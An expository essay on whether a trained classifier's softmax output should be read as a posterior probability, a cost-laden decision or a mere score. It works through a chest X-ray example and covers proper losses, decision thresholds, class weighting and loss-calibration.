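# Whether a trained classifier's softmax output is a belief, a decision, or neither

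## What a softmax output is, and three ways to read it

A classifier is a computer program that sorts inputs into categories, such as emails into spam and ordinary mail, or chest X-rays into those that show pneumonia and those that don't. Most neural network classifiers return a list of positive numbers that add up to one, with one number for each category, rather than a single category. The network's last step computes these numbers with a function called softmax, so they are called the softmax output.

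A softmax output looks like a set of probabilities, and users generally treat it as one. If a network returns 0.7 for spam, they take it to mean that the email has a 70% chance of being spam. Whether they are right affects how the number can be used. A doctor who has a real probability of pneumonia can weigh it against how bad she thinks it would be to miss a case. If the number already reflects someone else's view of which mistakes matter, adding her own would count the harm of those mistakes twice. If the number only ranks patients from less to more likely to have pneumonia, she can't use it in this calculation until someone works out what probability each score corresponds to.

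### From logits to a label

The network's final layer computes one score per class. These scores are the logits, and they can take any value, negative ones included. Softmax exponentiates each logit, which makes it positive, and then divides by the sum of the results, which makes the list add up to one. For class j with logit z(j):

softmax output for j = exp(z(j)) / (sum of exp(z(k)) over all classes k)

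*Softmax Regression*, a chapter in the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, uses the example of an image that might show a cat, a chicken or a dog. The logits are 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3. Their exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, which sum to about 13.1, so the softmax output is 0.21 for cat, 0.69 for chicken and 0.10 for dog. Softmax always keeps the classes in the same order as their logits. The output depends only on the gaps between logits, so adding 100 to all three would not change it. The gap of 1.2 between chicken and cat makes the chicken's output e^1.2, or about 3.3, times the cat's. With two classes, a single gap therefore determines the whole output, and softmax reduces to the older statistical method of logistic regression.

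The logits come from training, in which the developer shows the network many examples with known labels and adjusts its weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the output fits the label. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the number given to the correct class. For the image above, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37, if the image shows a chicken, and −log 0.10, or about 2.30, if it shows a dog. The loss grows without limit as the number given to the correct class approaches zero. Each training step moves a logit in proportion to the difference between the output and the label. If the photograph is labeled chicken, the step raises the chicken logit in proportion to 0.31 (the shortfall from 1) and lowers the cat and dog logits in proportion to 0.21 and 0.10.

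After training, most software reports the class with the largest number as the answer. With two classes, this amounts to a cut-off at 0.5, the default in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a page in scikit-learn's documentation, describes this default as most likely not optimal for the task at hand. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes that logistic regression is, strictly speaking, not a classifier by itself. It yields a score between 0 and 1, and somebody still has to choose the cut-off.

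Softmax alone does very little to justify calling its outputs probabilities. It guarantees positive numbers that sum to one, but it does so for any logits, including those of an untrained network with random weights. Some textbooks skip over this gap. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) goes straight from the fact that the outputs sum to one to the statement that they can be interpreted as probabilities. Course notes from the University of Illinois are more careful, saying that the normalised values "look like probabilities (for folks who want to see them as probabilities)". Any justification for the name must come from the training, and in particular from the loss.

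### One X-ray

A made-up example will help distinguish the possibilities. Suppose 10% of the chest X-rays in some population show pneumonia. One X-ray has a kind of faint shadow that is three times as common among X-rays with pneumonia as among those without. Before anyone looks at the image, the odds of pneumonia are 1 to 9. The shadow triples them to 3 to 9, or 1 to 3, which is a probability of 0.25.

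The posterior is the probability of a class given the input, in a stated population. If a quarter of the X-rays in the population that look like a given image show pneumonia, the posterior probability of pneumonia for that image is 0.25. A two-class network whose softmax output equals the posterior would give the image 0.25 for pneumonia and 0.75 for no pneumonia, so its pneumonia logit would be about 1.1 lower than the other logit.

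The example stipulates the posterior, but no hospital knows it in practice. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, point out that nobody ever observes the true posterior outside simulations, so a probability can't be checked against it the way a yes-or-no answer can be checked against a label. They also call "the true distribution of the data" an ill-defined notion, and prefer to speak of a reference distribution, which an analyst builds by choosing modelling assumptions and fitting them to data. Even without accepting that view, one can accept that people can check whether an output matches the posterior only indirectly, using many X-rays with known diagnoses.

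### When to treat an improbable disease

The doctor must now use the X-ray to decide whether to treat the patient or send him home. She could make two errors: a false alarm, which is treating a patient who does not have pneumonia, or a missed case, which is sending home a patient who does. We write p for the posterior and measure the harm of each error relative to handling the same patient correctly.

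If she treats, she errs only when the patient is healthy, so her expected cost is (1 − p) × C(false alarm). If she does not treat, she errs only when he is ill, and her expected cost is p × C(missed case). Treating is the cheaper course when the first quantity is smaller than the second. Solving for p gives the rule:

treat when p > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(missed case))

If a missed case is as bad as nine false alarms, the threshold for treating is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.10. For the X-ray in question, the expected loss, measured in false alarms, is 0.75 from treating and 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 from not treating. The doctor should therefore treat the patient, although he probably does not have pneumonia. Using the default cut-off of 0.5, which is right only when the two errors are equally bad, the doctor would have sent him home.

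Several fields have their own versions of this standard rule. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, observes that it can be rational to refuse a large credit card transaction that is most likely legitimate. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, give an opposite example, in which false positives are four times as bad as false negatives and the threshold rises to 0.8. In medicine the formula goes back to Pauker and Kassirer's threshold model, which Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. When B is nine times H, the threshold is again 0.10. Clinicians seem to do something similar intuitively. According to *Piloting a new method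 to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, they may treat malaria even when it is not very likely, but want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy.

It is easy to measure costs from different starting points by mistake. Elkan's example is a well-known dataset of German loan applicants, whose cost table assigns the bank a cost of 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one. The two entries should be equal, because a refused loan leaves the bank with the same money whoever the applicant was. The table counts a forgone profit as a loss, so its totals misrepresent the bank's money. Four good customers who repay their loans add up to a cost of 0, though the bank has earned 4. The doctor's costs above have the same form, since they compare each error with the correct treatment of the same patient. This does no harm when choosing between two actions, because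 the choice depends only on how much worse one action is than the other for an ill patient and for a healthy one. But the total of such costs does not measure what the hospital has gained or lost.

The rule also assumes that the probability and the harms are independent of each other. An untreated pneumonia, for example, must do the same harm whether the doctor thought it likely or unlikely. Djulbegovic and colleagues show that the assumption fails when doctors define a disease by the outcome that treatment should prevent, as with a recurrent blood clot. The outcome then enters the calculation twice, once in the probability and once in the harm. Pneumonia on an X-ray fits the assumption better, since the infection is either there or not, whatever happens to the patient later.

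If a softmax output really is the posterior p, one party can supply p and another can supply the costs of errors. This separation is the main practical attraction of reading the output as a posterior, and statisticians have argued for it for years. *Classification vs. Prediction* (2017), an essay from the biostatistics department at Vanderbilt University, calls classification a premature decision in many settings, because whoever builds the classifier fixes the costs of errors for the person who bears them. Any decision maker can use a probability, while a classification rule needs rebuilding each time the costs change. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) gives the example of software that recognises speakers by voice. Failing to recognise the right speaker may matter much more when searching for a person in a pile of recordings than when checking a bank customer's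 identity, and the developer often cannot know how the software will be used.

### Belief, decision or score

The 0.25 might be a belief, a decision or a score. Each reading implies different predictions about how the number behaves, and these predictions serve as working definitions of the three words.

If the output is a belief, it should match the facts, so the X-ray with the faint shadow should get about 0.25, as should other X-rays with the same posterior. The output should not depend on how harmful errors are, because the harm of missing pneumonia has no bearing on whether this patient has it. It should also change with the evidence and the base rate by the amounts that probability theory requires. In the same population, an image with features six times as common with pneumonia as without it should get 0.40. In a clinic where a quarter of X-rays show pneumonia, the original image should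 get 0.50, because the shadow triples the prior odds of 1 to 3, assuming pneumonia looks the same in both places. Philosophers usually require more of a belief, but an output that failed these tests would probably not qualify.

The condition about costs refers to the costs in the training loss. Testing it means asking what output the same image would get from a network trained with different costs for each kind of error. If the hospital changes its mind about missed cases after training, the output for a given image stays the same because the network's weights are fixed. This is true on every reading, so it doesn't help us choose between them.

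On the decision reading, a softmax output is selected because it lowers a loss, and it changes when the loss does. The course text *Decisions* argues that an algorithm which produces one result where several were possible must have chosen among them internally, and it asks where the probabilities and utilities behind the choice are. That argument applies most directly to a label, and a softmax output doesn't commit to one. But decision theory allows a wider notion of decision. Ferrer and Ramos count a whole distribution over the classes as a possible "soft" decision, which incurs a loss, such as cross-entropy, once the true class is known.

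*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) builds a model on this idea and tests it on real chest X-rays. The model describes the machine as first forming a probability for each class, then selecting the output with the lowest expected loss. Autor and colleagues stress that this is an "as if" description and that the network need not go through these steps. If the developer multiplies the loss on pneumonia images by nine, to reflect the cost of missing a case, their formula implies that the best output for the X-ray in the example rises from 0.25 to (9 × 0.25) / (9 × 0.25 + 0.75) = 0.75. Picking the larger of the two numbers now leads to treatment, as the cost rule recommends, because the costs are built into the output instead of the threshold. Anyone who read 0.75 as the chance of pneumonia would overstate that chance threefold.

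The belief and decision readings are much harder to separate under ordinary cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is a strictly proper loss, meaning that expected loss is lowest when the output equals the posterior, so an ideal belief and an ideal decision would be the same number.

The third possibility is that the output is only a score, neither a belief nor a decision. A score ranks inputs, such as X-rays from most to least suspicious, but its size means nothing until someone supplies an outside rule for interpreting it. Support vector machines, an older type of classifier, produce scores of this kind. Silva Filho and colleagues explain that these scores are distances from a boundary between the classes, and that practitioners fit a separate curve to turn them into probabilities.

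It can be harder to recognise that an output is only a score when it already lies between 0 and 1. Elkan discusses naive Bayes, a simple method that assumes an input's features are independent of one another within each class. Its outputs look like probabilities and tend to rank examples correctly, but they are usually too close to 0 or 1. He advises finding a threshold by experiment instead of using the formula. A doctor with this sort of score could collect past X-rays with known diagnoses and look for the score at which one in ten patients had pneumonia. She would still use the 0.10 from the cost rule, but she would apply it to the pneumonia rate in the patients' records instead of the network's output.

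A network may pass some of these tests and fail others. It could rank X-rays well but give probabilities that are too extreme, or be accurate in one hospital and wrong in the next. It is therefore safer to apply the tests one at a time, starting with why we would expect the output to match the posterior.

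## Why cross-entropy should make the output a posterior

The usual argument for reading a softmax output as a posterior has two premises. The first is that, for any input, expected cross-entropy is lowest when the output equals the posterior. The second is that training finds the network with the lowest expected cross-entropy. If both are true, a trained network outputs the posterior for every input, including 0.25 for the X-ray with the faint shadow. The first premise is a theorem with a short proof. The argument is most likely to fail at the second, which depends on the data, the network and the training procedure.

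### Expected loss at a single input

Take all the X-rays in the population that look exactly like the one in the example. A quarter of them show pneumonia. The network receives the same input each time, so it must give all of them the same number q for pneumonia and 1 − q for no pneumonia. Its loss is −ln q on each X-ray that shows pneumonia and −ln(1 − q) on each of the others, where ln is the natural logarithm. If p is the posterior, the average over these X-rays is

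expected loss = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

To find the lowest point, differentiate with respect to q. The slope is

(q − p) / (q(1 − q))

The denominator is positive whenever q lies between 0 and 1, so the slope is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it. The expected loss therefore has a single lowest point, at q = p. For the X-ray, the expected loss is 0.562 at an output of 0.25, compared with 0.655 at 0.10 and 0.693 at 0.50. It is above zero even at 0.25 because the image doesn't determine the diagnosis, and no single output gives zero loss for both ill and healthy patients.

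The result holds for any number of classes. On average, an output q costs more than the posterior p by

sum of p(k) × ln(p(k) / q(k)) over all classes k

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It can't be negative, because ln x is at most x − 1 for any positive x, with equality only at x = 1. The sum of p(k) × ln(q(k) / p(k)) is therefore at most the sum of q(k) − p(k), which is zero because both distributions add up to one. The divergence is minus the first sum, so its minimum is zero, which it reaches only when q(k) = p(k) for every class.

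A network can learn to output 0.25 for pneumonia even though every label in its training data is either pneumonia or no pneumonia. Each training step moves a logit in proportion to the gap between label and output. If a quarter of the X-rays have pneumonia and the output is 0.25, those X-rays push the pneumonia logit up in proportion to 0.75, and the other three quarters push it down in proportion to 0.25. On average these pushes cancel. At any other output they don't, and further training moves the output toward 0.25.

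Duda and Hart had established the two-class result for squared error by 1973, but neural network researchers were slow to learn of it. Richard and Lippmann (1991), in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*, gave short proofs for both squared error and cross-entropy because they found the connection poorly understood. They pointed out that outputs far from 0 and 1 may only mean that the classes overlap, as they do for the X-ray, though researchers often took such outputs as a sign that a network needed more training.

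### Losses with a different best output

The proof depends on the choice of loss. A loss is proper if no report has a lower expected loss than the true posterior, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher one. Cross-entropy is strictly proper, and so is squared error, which is (1 − q)² when the patient has pneumonia and q² when he does not. The expected squared error has slope 2(q − p), which is again zero only at q = p.

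Counting mistakes at a cut-off of 0.5 gives a loss that is proper but not strictly proper. For the X-ray, every output below 0.5 has the same expected loss of 0.25, so an output of 0.02 does as well as the true probability of 0.25. Absolute error, the distance between output and label, is not proper. For the X-ray, an output of q has an expected absolute error of 0.25(1 − q) + 0.75q, or 0.25 + 0.5q, which is lowest at q = 0. A perfectly trained network would therefore output 0 for an image where the chance of pneumonia is one in four. *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) shows that of all the losses that raise this distance to a fixed power, only the square is proper.

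An improper loss need not destroy the information, however. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Any Reasonable Cost Function Can Be Used for a Posteriori Probability Approximation*, prove that with two classes, a formula can convert the best output under many other losses into the posterior. They call a loss reasonable if it is smooth, equals zero only when the output matches the label, and grows as the output moves away from the label. At the best output, the pull from the ill patients balances the pull from the healthy ones. Let A be the slope of the loss at output q when the label is "no pneumonia", and B the slope when the label is "pneumonia". The balance is then (1 − p)A + pB = 0, and solving for p gives

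posterior = A / (A − B)

One of their examples is the fourth power of the distance between output and label, for which the formula becomes q³ / (q³ + (1 − q)³). A perfectly trained network would give the X-ray about 0.41 instead of 0.25, and putting 0.41 into the formula returns 0.25. With cross-entropy, the formula returns q itself, so no conversion is necessary. With absolute error, the slopes are always 1 and −1, so the formula returns 0.5 whatever q is. The theorem doesn't cover absolute error, which has a sharp corner at the label and so isn't smooth.

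The conversion depends only on the loss, so anyone who knows which loss the developer used can apply it. Saerens and colleagues credit the underlying result to Lindley, who proved it in 1982 for people rather than machines. In one of his examples, a physician states a number for her uncertainty about a diagnosis and later receives a score based on that number and whether the patient had the disease.

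The theorem requires the converted value to rise steadily with q, since otherwise the expected loss can have several low points. With more than two classes, Saerens and colleagues could show only what the conversion must be if one exists. Still, an output that isn't the posterior can be more than a score, because it can determine the posterior. A doctor who read the 0.41 as the patient's risk would overestimate that risk, but the 0.41 determines the true risk exactly. The same is true of the 0.75 that comes from weighting missed pneumonia nine times as heavily.

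### What training has to achieve

The second premise is that training reaches the lowest expected loss. This requires enough data, a network able to represent the posterior, and an optimiser that finds the right weights.

Data matter because the developer can't compute the expected loss, an average over the whole population, so she minimises the average over her training set instead. If every image in that set is unique, each has a single label, and the training loss is lowest when the network gives that label a number close to 1. A network learns to output 0.25 only if it treats similar images alike and the training set contains enough of them to show that about a quarter have pneumonia.

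The proof for a single input extends to the whole population if the network can represent the posterior, meaning that some setting of its weights gives the right output for every input at once. The overall expected loss is an average of the expected losses at each input, so this setting minimises the average by minimising the loss at every input. If changing one output also changes others, such a setting may not exist. Even if it does, training has to find it. Saerens and colleagues assume both that the setting exists and that training finds it, which they together call "perfect training". They also assume unlimited data.

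Richard and Lippmann tested these conditions in simulations. They generated data from distributions they chose, so they could calculate the true posterior and compare the network's output with it. Each input was a single number, and the classes were equally common. With 4,000 training examples per class and 24 units in the network's middle layer, the output followed the posterior closely for common inputs and less closely for rare ones. The match got worse when they cut the examples to 3,000 and then 1,000 per class, and when they cut the units to 12 and then 4. It was also fairly sensitive to the step size, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, so they had to choose it carefully.

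Richard and Lippmann included softmax outputs in their simulations but did not prove the result for them. *How do we interpret the outputs of a neural network trained on classification?* (Xie, 2025), published at ICLR, a major machine learning conference, proves it and repeats the test with current software. Again each input is a single number. The computer picks one of two classes with equal probability, then draws the number from that class's bell curve. Bayes' rule gives the exact posterior for every input, and Xie compares it with the network's output at several points in training. In the table below, a batch is a small group of examples that the network processes before each weight update.

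| Class 1 (mean, standard deviation) | Class 2 (mean, standard deviation) | Match between output and posterior |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 3, 1 | Nearly identical after 100 batches |
| 0, 2 | 1, 1 | Visible gaps after 100 batches, reasonably close after 1,000 |
| 0, 2 | 3, 1 | Still clearly wrong after 10,000 batches |

In the easiest task, the posterior for class 1 is a smooth curve that falls from 1 to 0 as the input increases. Widening the bell curve for class 1 makes the problem harder. The wider curve is higher at both ends, so the posterior for class 1 starts high, falls below 0.5, and then rises above it again. The network can learn this shape, but it needs about ten times as much training.

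In the last task, Xie only moves the center of class 2 from 1 to 3. The posterior keeps much the same shape, yet the network learns only the first crossing. Xie suggests that the network has too few examples around the second crossing to learn from, and the two bell curves support this explanation. In the middle task, they put the second crossing at about 2.9, with about 5% of examples beyond it. In the last task, they put it at about 6.4, with only about 0.05% beyond it.

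Rare inputs barely affect the average loss. Suppose that one X-ray in a thousand has the faint shadow. If the network outputs 0.10 instead of 0.25 for those images, its expected loss on them rises from 0.562 to 0.655, but its average loss over all X-rays rises by less than 0.0001. A network can therefore come very close to the lowest possible average loss and still be badly wrong about this patient, so a low average loss, though good evidence about typical inputs, is weak evidence about any particular unusual one.

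In these experiments, the output matched the posterior when the argument's conditions held and departed from it in the expected way when they didn't. We can't infer from them how close a real X-ray classifier comes to the posterior, because their inputs are single numbers, while an X-ray has many thousands of pixels. No training set could cover the possible images as densely as these simulations covered their one dimension.

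### Whether the output is still a decision

Suppose training succeeds completely and the X-ray gets 0.25. Someone who favours the decision reading could still call this number a decision, because training produced it by lowering a loss.

Philosophers have studied a similar question about human beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes a theory that applies decision theory to states of belief instead of actions, scoring each state by how well it represents the world. In this theory, whether someone should believe a claim outright depends on how she values truth and error. Suppose her credence, or degree of belief, is 0.65. If a false belief is twice as bad as a true one is good, she should believe the claim only if her credence is above 2/3, so she should suspend judgment. If a false belief is only one and a half times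 as bad, the threshold falls to 0.6 and she should believe the claim, even though her evidence and credence are the same.

An ideal softmax output does not depend on costs in this way, though a classifier's label does, as the doctor's choice of threshold showed. The same report is best under every strictly proper loss, so a perfectly trained network gives the X-ray 0.25 whether the developer used cross-entropy, squared error or another such loss. *Accuracy, Estimates, and Representation Results* (2024) explains strict propriety as the requirement that probabilities have the highest expected accuracy when the expectation is calculated with those same probabilities. Someone whose credence in pneumonia is 0.25 therefore expects 0.25 to score better than any other number, whichever of these losses is used.

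We can accept that the output is a decision in the broad sense and still read it as a posterior. If the best report is the same under all these losses, the output does not vary with the penalties in the training loss, so it passes one of the tests for a belief.

However, it passes only if the developer uses a strictly proper loss. The fourth-power loss would give 0.41 and absolute error would give 0. Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, argues that the restriction to strictly proper losses is hard to justify on grounds of accuracy alone, since absolute error is a natural measure of distance from the truth. But he shows that absolute error leads to absurd results. For example, someone will draw a ball at random from an urn containing one red, one green and one blue ball. A person with credence 1/3 in each color has a total absolute error of 4/3 whichever ball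 comes out. A person with credence 0 in all three has a total error of 1, although she is certain to be wrong about one of them.

This is a serious problem for philosophers who want to derive the rules of rational belief from accuracy. It is less serious for a developer who wants posteriors, because strictly proper losses are the ones whose expected value is minimized only by the posterior.

### A loss as a sum of threshold decisions

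One rejoinder to this reply comes from the mathematics of proper losses. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, developed a way to compare forecasters that includes proper losses and choices between two actions as special cases. Buja and colleagues use his theorem to show that a proper loss is a weighted sum of the losses from many yes-or-no decisions, each with its own threshold.

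We can rescale the doctor's losses to add up to 1, so that a false alarm has a loss of c and a missed case has a loss of 1 − c. Her threshold for treating is then exactly c, which is 0.10 in the example. We can also imagine a doctor for every threshold between 0 and 1, all using the same output q. Each treats the patient if q is above her threshold.

If the patient has pneumonia, every doctor with a threshold above q misses it, at a cost of 1 − c. If he is healthy, every doctor with a threshold below q raises a false alarm, at a cost of c. Let w(c) be the weight on the doctor with threshold c. Adding up the costs gives

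loss if pneumonia = integral from q to 1 of (1 − c) × w(c) dc

loss if no pneumonia = integral from 0 to q of c × w(c) dc

Essentially every proper loss has this form for some choice of weights, apart from constants that don't change the best output. The loss is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds has some positive weight.

For squared error the weight is 2 at every threshold. Integrating 2(1 − c) from q to 1 gives (1 − q)², and integrating 2c from 0 to q gives q², which are the two losses that define squared error. (Buja and colleagues list the weight as 1, which halves both losses without changing the best output.) For cross-entropy the weight is 1/(c(1 − c)). The factor 1 − c cancels in the first integral, leaving the integral of 1/c from q to 1, which is −ln q. In the second, c cancels, leaving the integral of 1/(1 − c) from 0 to q, which is −ln(1 − q).

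As a sum of decisions, squared error weights all thresholds equally, whereas cross-entropy puts about 2.8 times as much weight on a threshold of 0.10 as on one of 0.50, and about 25 times as much on a threshold of 0.01. Suppose a network gives the X-ray a probability of 0.40 instead of the correct 0.25. A doctor with a threshold of 0.10 treats the patient either way, and one with a threshold of 0.50 sends him home either way. Only doctors with thresholds between 0.25 and 0.40 make a worse choice because of the error, so the penalty for the error depends on how much weight the loss puts on those thresholds.

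Both the reply and the rejoinder follow from one formula. For any smooth proper loss, the slope of the expected loss is

(q − p) × w(q)

The first factor is the same for every strictly proper loss, and it puts the minimum expected loss at p. The second factor varies between losses and determines how steeply the expected loss rises as the output moves away from p. The developer's choice among strictly proper losses therefore doesn't change which output is best, but it does change how heavily the loss penalizes each kind of error.

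Levinstein interprets the weights as expectations about future decisions. Someone with a credence of 0.3 in rain may later have to decide whether to carry an umbrella, drive instead of walking, or accept a bet, and she doesn't yet know which. Averaging the losses from the decisions she might face gives a proper loss, and the right one for her depends on which decisions she expects. A developer who chose cross-entropy for this reason would expect many users whose thresholds are close to 0 or 1.

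Few developers choose cross-entropy for this reason. Its standard justification is maximum likelihood, the principle of choosing the parameters that make the observed labels most probable, which doesn't involve decisions. Even the factor 1/(c(1 − c)) has a purely statistical interpretation. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with probability c is c(1 − c), so cross-entropy puts more weight where outcomes vary less and each example is more informative. Buja and colleagues call this weighting the efficient choice when the model is accurate. The decomposition doesn't prove that anyone built a view about costs into the network, but the weighting affects the fit in the same way whatever the developer's reasons.

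They have no effect if the network can match the posterior everywhere, because then every doctor gets the best possible advice. They also have no effect if the network's only limitation is that it can't tell certain images apart, because under every strictly proper loss it then does best by giving those images their average rate of pneumonia. For example, a network that ignored the image would do best to output 0.10, the rate in the whole population.

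The weights a loss gives to different thresholds matter when improving the output for one image makes it worse for another. The network must then accept errors at some thresholds to reduce them at others, and the loss determines which errors are reduced. Buja and colleagues show this with simple linear models, which perform better at some thresholds when the loss gives those thresholds more weight.

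They expect flexible models to benefit less, and Richard and Lippmann's simulations are consistent with this. With 24 middle-layer units and 4,000 examples per class, squared error, cross-entropy and softmax with the logarithmic loss all gave similarly accurate posteriors. But flexibility is not enough when data are scarce. Zhan, Zhou and Shen (2026), in *Generative Cross-Entropy*, propose a loss that compares each example's output with the outputs for other examples in the same batch. They prove that, under a mild condition on the data, its expected value is lowest only at the posterior, as with ordinary cross-entropy. Yet they report that, on image datasets cut to 2,000 or 5,000 examples, networks trained with their loss were more accurate and better calibrated than those trained with cross-entropy.

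Since both losses have the same ideal output, at least one set of networks must have failed to reach it. The new loss does not score examples one at a time, so the threshold weights can't explain the difference. The comparison shows that two losses with the same target can lead to different outputs when training doesn't reach that target. A perfect output would be equally useful to the doctor with a threshold of 0.10 under any strictly proper loss, but if the output is imperfect, the size and direction of its error for her patient may depend on which loss the developer chose.

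## Whether belief and loss can be told apart from the outputs

A perfectly trained network outputs the posterior if its loss is strictly proper. Many developers, however, weight errors on one class more heavily, which moves the output that minimizes the loss away from the posterior. Someone who sees only the outputs then has to work out how much of each number comes from the evidence in the image and how much from the loss.

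### The best output under class weights

A class weight is a factor that multiplies the training loss on examples of one class. Some developers use class weights because certain errors do more harm than others. Others only want to stop a common class from dominating training. In the running example, a missed case is as bad as nine false alarms, and healthy X-rays outnumber those with pneumonia nine to one, so a developer with either aim might weight pneumonia 9 to 1.

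With class weights, the cross-entropy for an example of class k is −weight(k) × ln q(k), where q(k) is the output for that class. The average over all images that look exactly alike is

expected loss = −sum of weight(k) × p(k) × ln q(k) over all classes k

where p(k) is the posterior. Without the weights, this is the quantity that the posterior minimises. With them, we can reuse the same proof. Let W be the sum of all the products weight(k) × p(k). If we divide each product by W, the results are positive and add up to one, so they form a probability distribution. The expected loss is then W times the ordinary expected cross-entropy for a population with that distribution. Since W does not depend on the output, the lowest point is at

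best output for k = weight(k) × p(k) / (sum of weight(j) × p(j) over all classes j)

For the X-ray with the faint shadow, this gives 0.75 for pneumonia, as the formula of Autor and colleagues does. The weight multiplies the odds of pneumonia by nine for every image, so the odds for this one rise from 1:3 to 3:1. This adds ln 9, or about 2.2, to the gap between the two logits. Because the shift is the same for every image, the X-rays keep their order from least to most suspicious.

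The derivation would work equally well with squared error or any other strictly proper loss, because the weights turn the problem into an unweighted one for a different distribution. Three economists, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, prove the two-class result for all smooth, strictly proper losses. They also give the formula that reverses it. If b is pneumonia's share of the total weight, here 0.9, and q is the output for pneumonia, then

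posterior = (1 − b) × q / (b + (1 − 2b) × q)

For an output of 0.75, the numerator is 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075 and the denominator is 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.30, so the formula gives 0.25. With more than two classes, one can divide each output by its class weight and rescale the results to add up to one.

If the doctor skips this step and applies her threshold of 0.10 directly to the weighted output, she will treat every patient whose true probability is above about 0.012, as if a missed case were as bad as 81 false alarms. A patient with a 5% chance of pneumonia would get an output of 0.32, so she would treat him, although under her own rule she should send him home.

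### Three origins of an output of 0.75

Suppose the doctor receives a network without documentation, and it outputs 0.75 for pneumonia on an X-ray. Even if training succeeded perfectly, this number could have arisen in at least three ways.

If the classifier outputs 0.75 for pneumonia, the developer may have used ordinary cross-entropy on X-rays from the original population, in which case the posterior is also 0.75. The image would need features 27 times as common with pneumonia as without it, to turn prior odds of 1 to 9 into 3 to 1. Alternatively, the image may have only the faint shadow and a posterior of 0.25, and the developer may have weighted pneumonia 9 to 1. Or the developer may have resampled the data instead, so that half the training X-rays showed pneumonia, either by including each pneumonia X-ray nine times or by discarding eight of every nine healthy ones. The shadow is three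 times as common with pneumonia as without it, so after resampling it turns even odds into 3 to 1.

| Training loss | Pneumonia in the training data | Posterior in the original population | Pneumonia rate among held-out X-rays scored 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 10% | 0.75 | 75% |
| Pneumonia weighted 9 to 1 | 10% | 0.25 | 25% |
| Unweighted | 50%, after resampling | 0.25 | 25% |

The last column shows how the doctor can tell whether the output is the posterior. She needs X-rays with known diagnoses that the developer did not use in training, and she measures the pneumonia rate among those the network scores at about 0.75. A hundred such X-rays would be plenty, because the standard error of the rate would be about four percentage points and the two possible rates are fifty points apart.

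These X-rays must come from the original population. If the doctor used a test set in which half the images showed pneumonia, then for both the weighted network and the one trained on resampled data, 75% of the images scored 0.75 would show pneumonia. Both networks would appear to output the posterior, but it would be the posterior for a population that her patients don't belong to.

An outsider cannot tell whether a network was trained with weighting or resampling, however many labelled X-rays they test it on. Including a pneumonia X-ray nine times in the training data adds its loss to the total nine times, and giving it a weight of nine has the same effect. The two networks therefore have the same best output for every image. Caplin and colleagues show that their formula for undoing class weights is algebraically equivalent to one other researchers had derived for undoing resampling. They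 add that real training runs may differ, since each method can affect how training proceeds, but an outsider with only one finished network has no second network to compare it with.

The training record shows whether the developer resampled the images or weighted the loss, because it includes the loss code and a list of the training images. The doctor can divide the odds by nine in either case, so the answer makes no practical difference to them, but it does affect how we describe the number. After resampling, 0.75 is a correct posterior for a population in which half the X-rays show pneumonia, whereas after weighting it is a report that the loss has pushed up from 0.25. The same function could therefore be an accurate belief about one population or a slanted report about another. The record may still not show what the developer thought about harm, since a weight of nine could reflect the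 harm of missed cases or just the rarity of pneumonia.

### Loss-calibration

When the loss is known, we can check the outputs against it. Like Autor and colleagues, Caplin and colleagues model the network as forming a posterior and then reporting the number with the lowest expected loss. In their model, the network derives the posterior by Bayes' rule from a signal, which represents the information it extracts from the image. They use a signal rather than the full image because an image might settle the diagnosis for a perfect reader but leave a network with limited training data uncertain.

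They test the model by checking for a property they call loss-calibration. The outputs are loss-calibrated if, for every score the network gives, no other number would lower the training loss if it replaced that score on all the X-rays that received it.

Suppose a network gives a pneumonia score of 0.75 to 1,000 X-rays, of which 250 show pneumonia. With pneumonia weighted 9 to 1, the total loss on these images is about 1,687. Changing all the scores to 0.50 would raise it to 2,079, and changing them to 0.25 would raise it to 3,335. The loss is lowest at 0.75, so this score passes the test. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the total loss is about 1,112, and changing the scores to 0.25 would cut it to 562. The same outputs on the same images and labels therefore pass the test for the weighted loss but fail it for the unweighted one.

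For a strictly proper loss, loss-calibration is the same as calibration, meaning that outputs match frequencies. With any other loss, a classifier can be loss-calibrated without being calibrated, as in this case, where only 25% of the images scored 0.75 show pneumonia.

The paper's central theorem is that outputs are loss-calibrated if and only if one can represent them as loss-minimising reports of Bayesian posteriors. The representation must start from the actual class frequencies, derive each posterior from a signal by Bayes' rule, and choose the best report for that posterior. It must also reproduce how often each score occurs with each label.

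To prove the equivalence, suppose first that the outputs are loss-calibrated, and treat each score as the signal. The posterior after the signal "0.75" is the pneumonia rate among images with that score, which is 0.25 in the example. Loss-calibration guarantees that 0.75 is the best report for this posterior, so a representation exists. Conversely, suppose a representation exists. Several signals may lead to a report of 0.75, but 0.75 must be the best report for each of them. It is therefore also the best single report for all of them together, so replacing it with another number can't lower the loss.

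By the same theorem, the inverse formula can be used when each posterior has exactly one best report and no two posteriors have the same best report. Outputs are then loss-calibrated if and only if the corrected outputs are calibrated. In the example, the formula turns 0.75 into 0.25, the pneumonia rate among the 1,000 X-rays.

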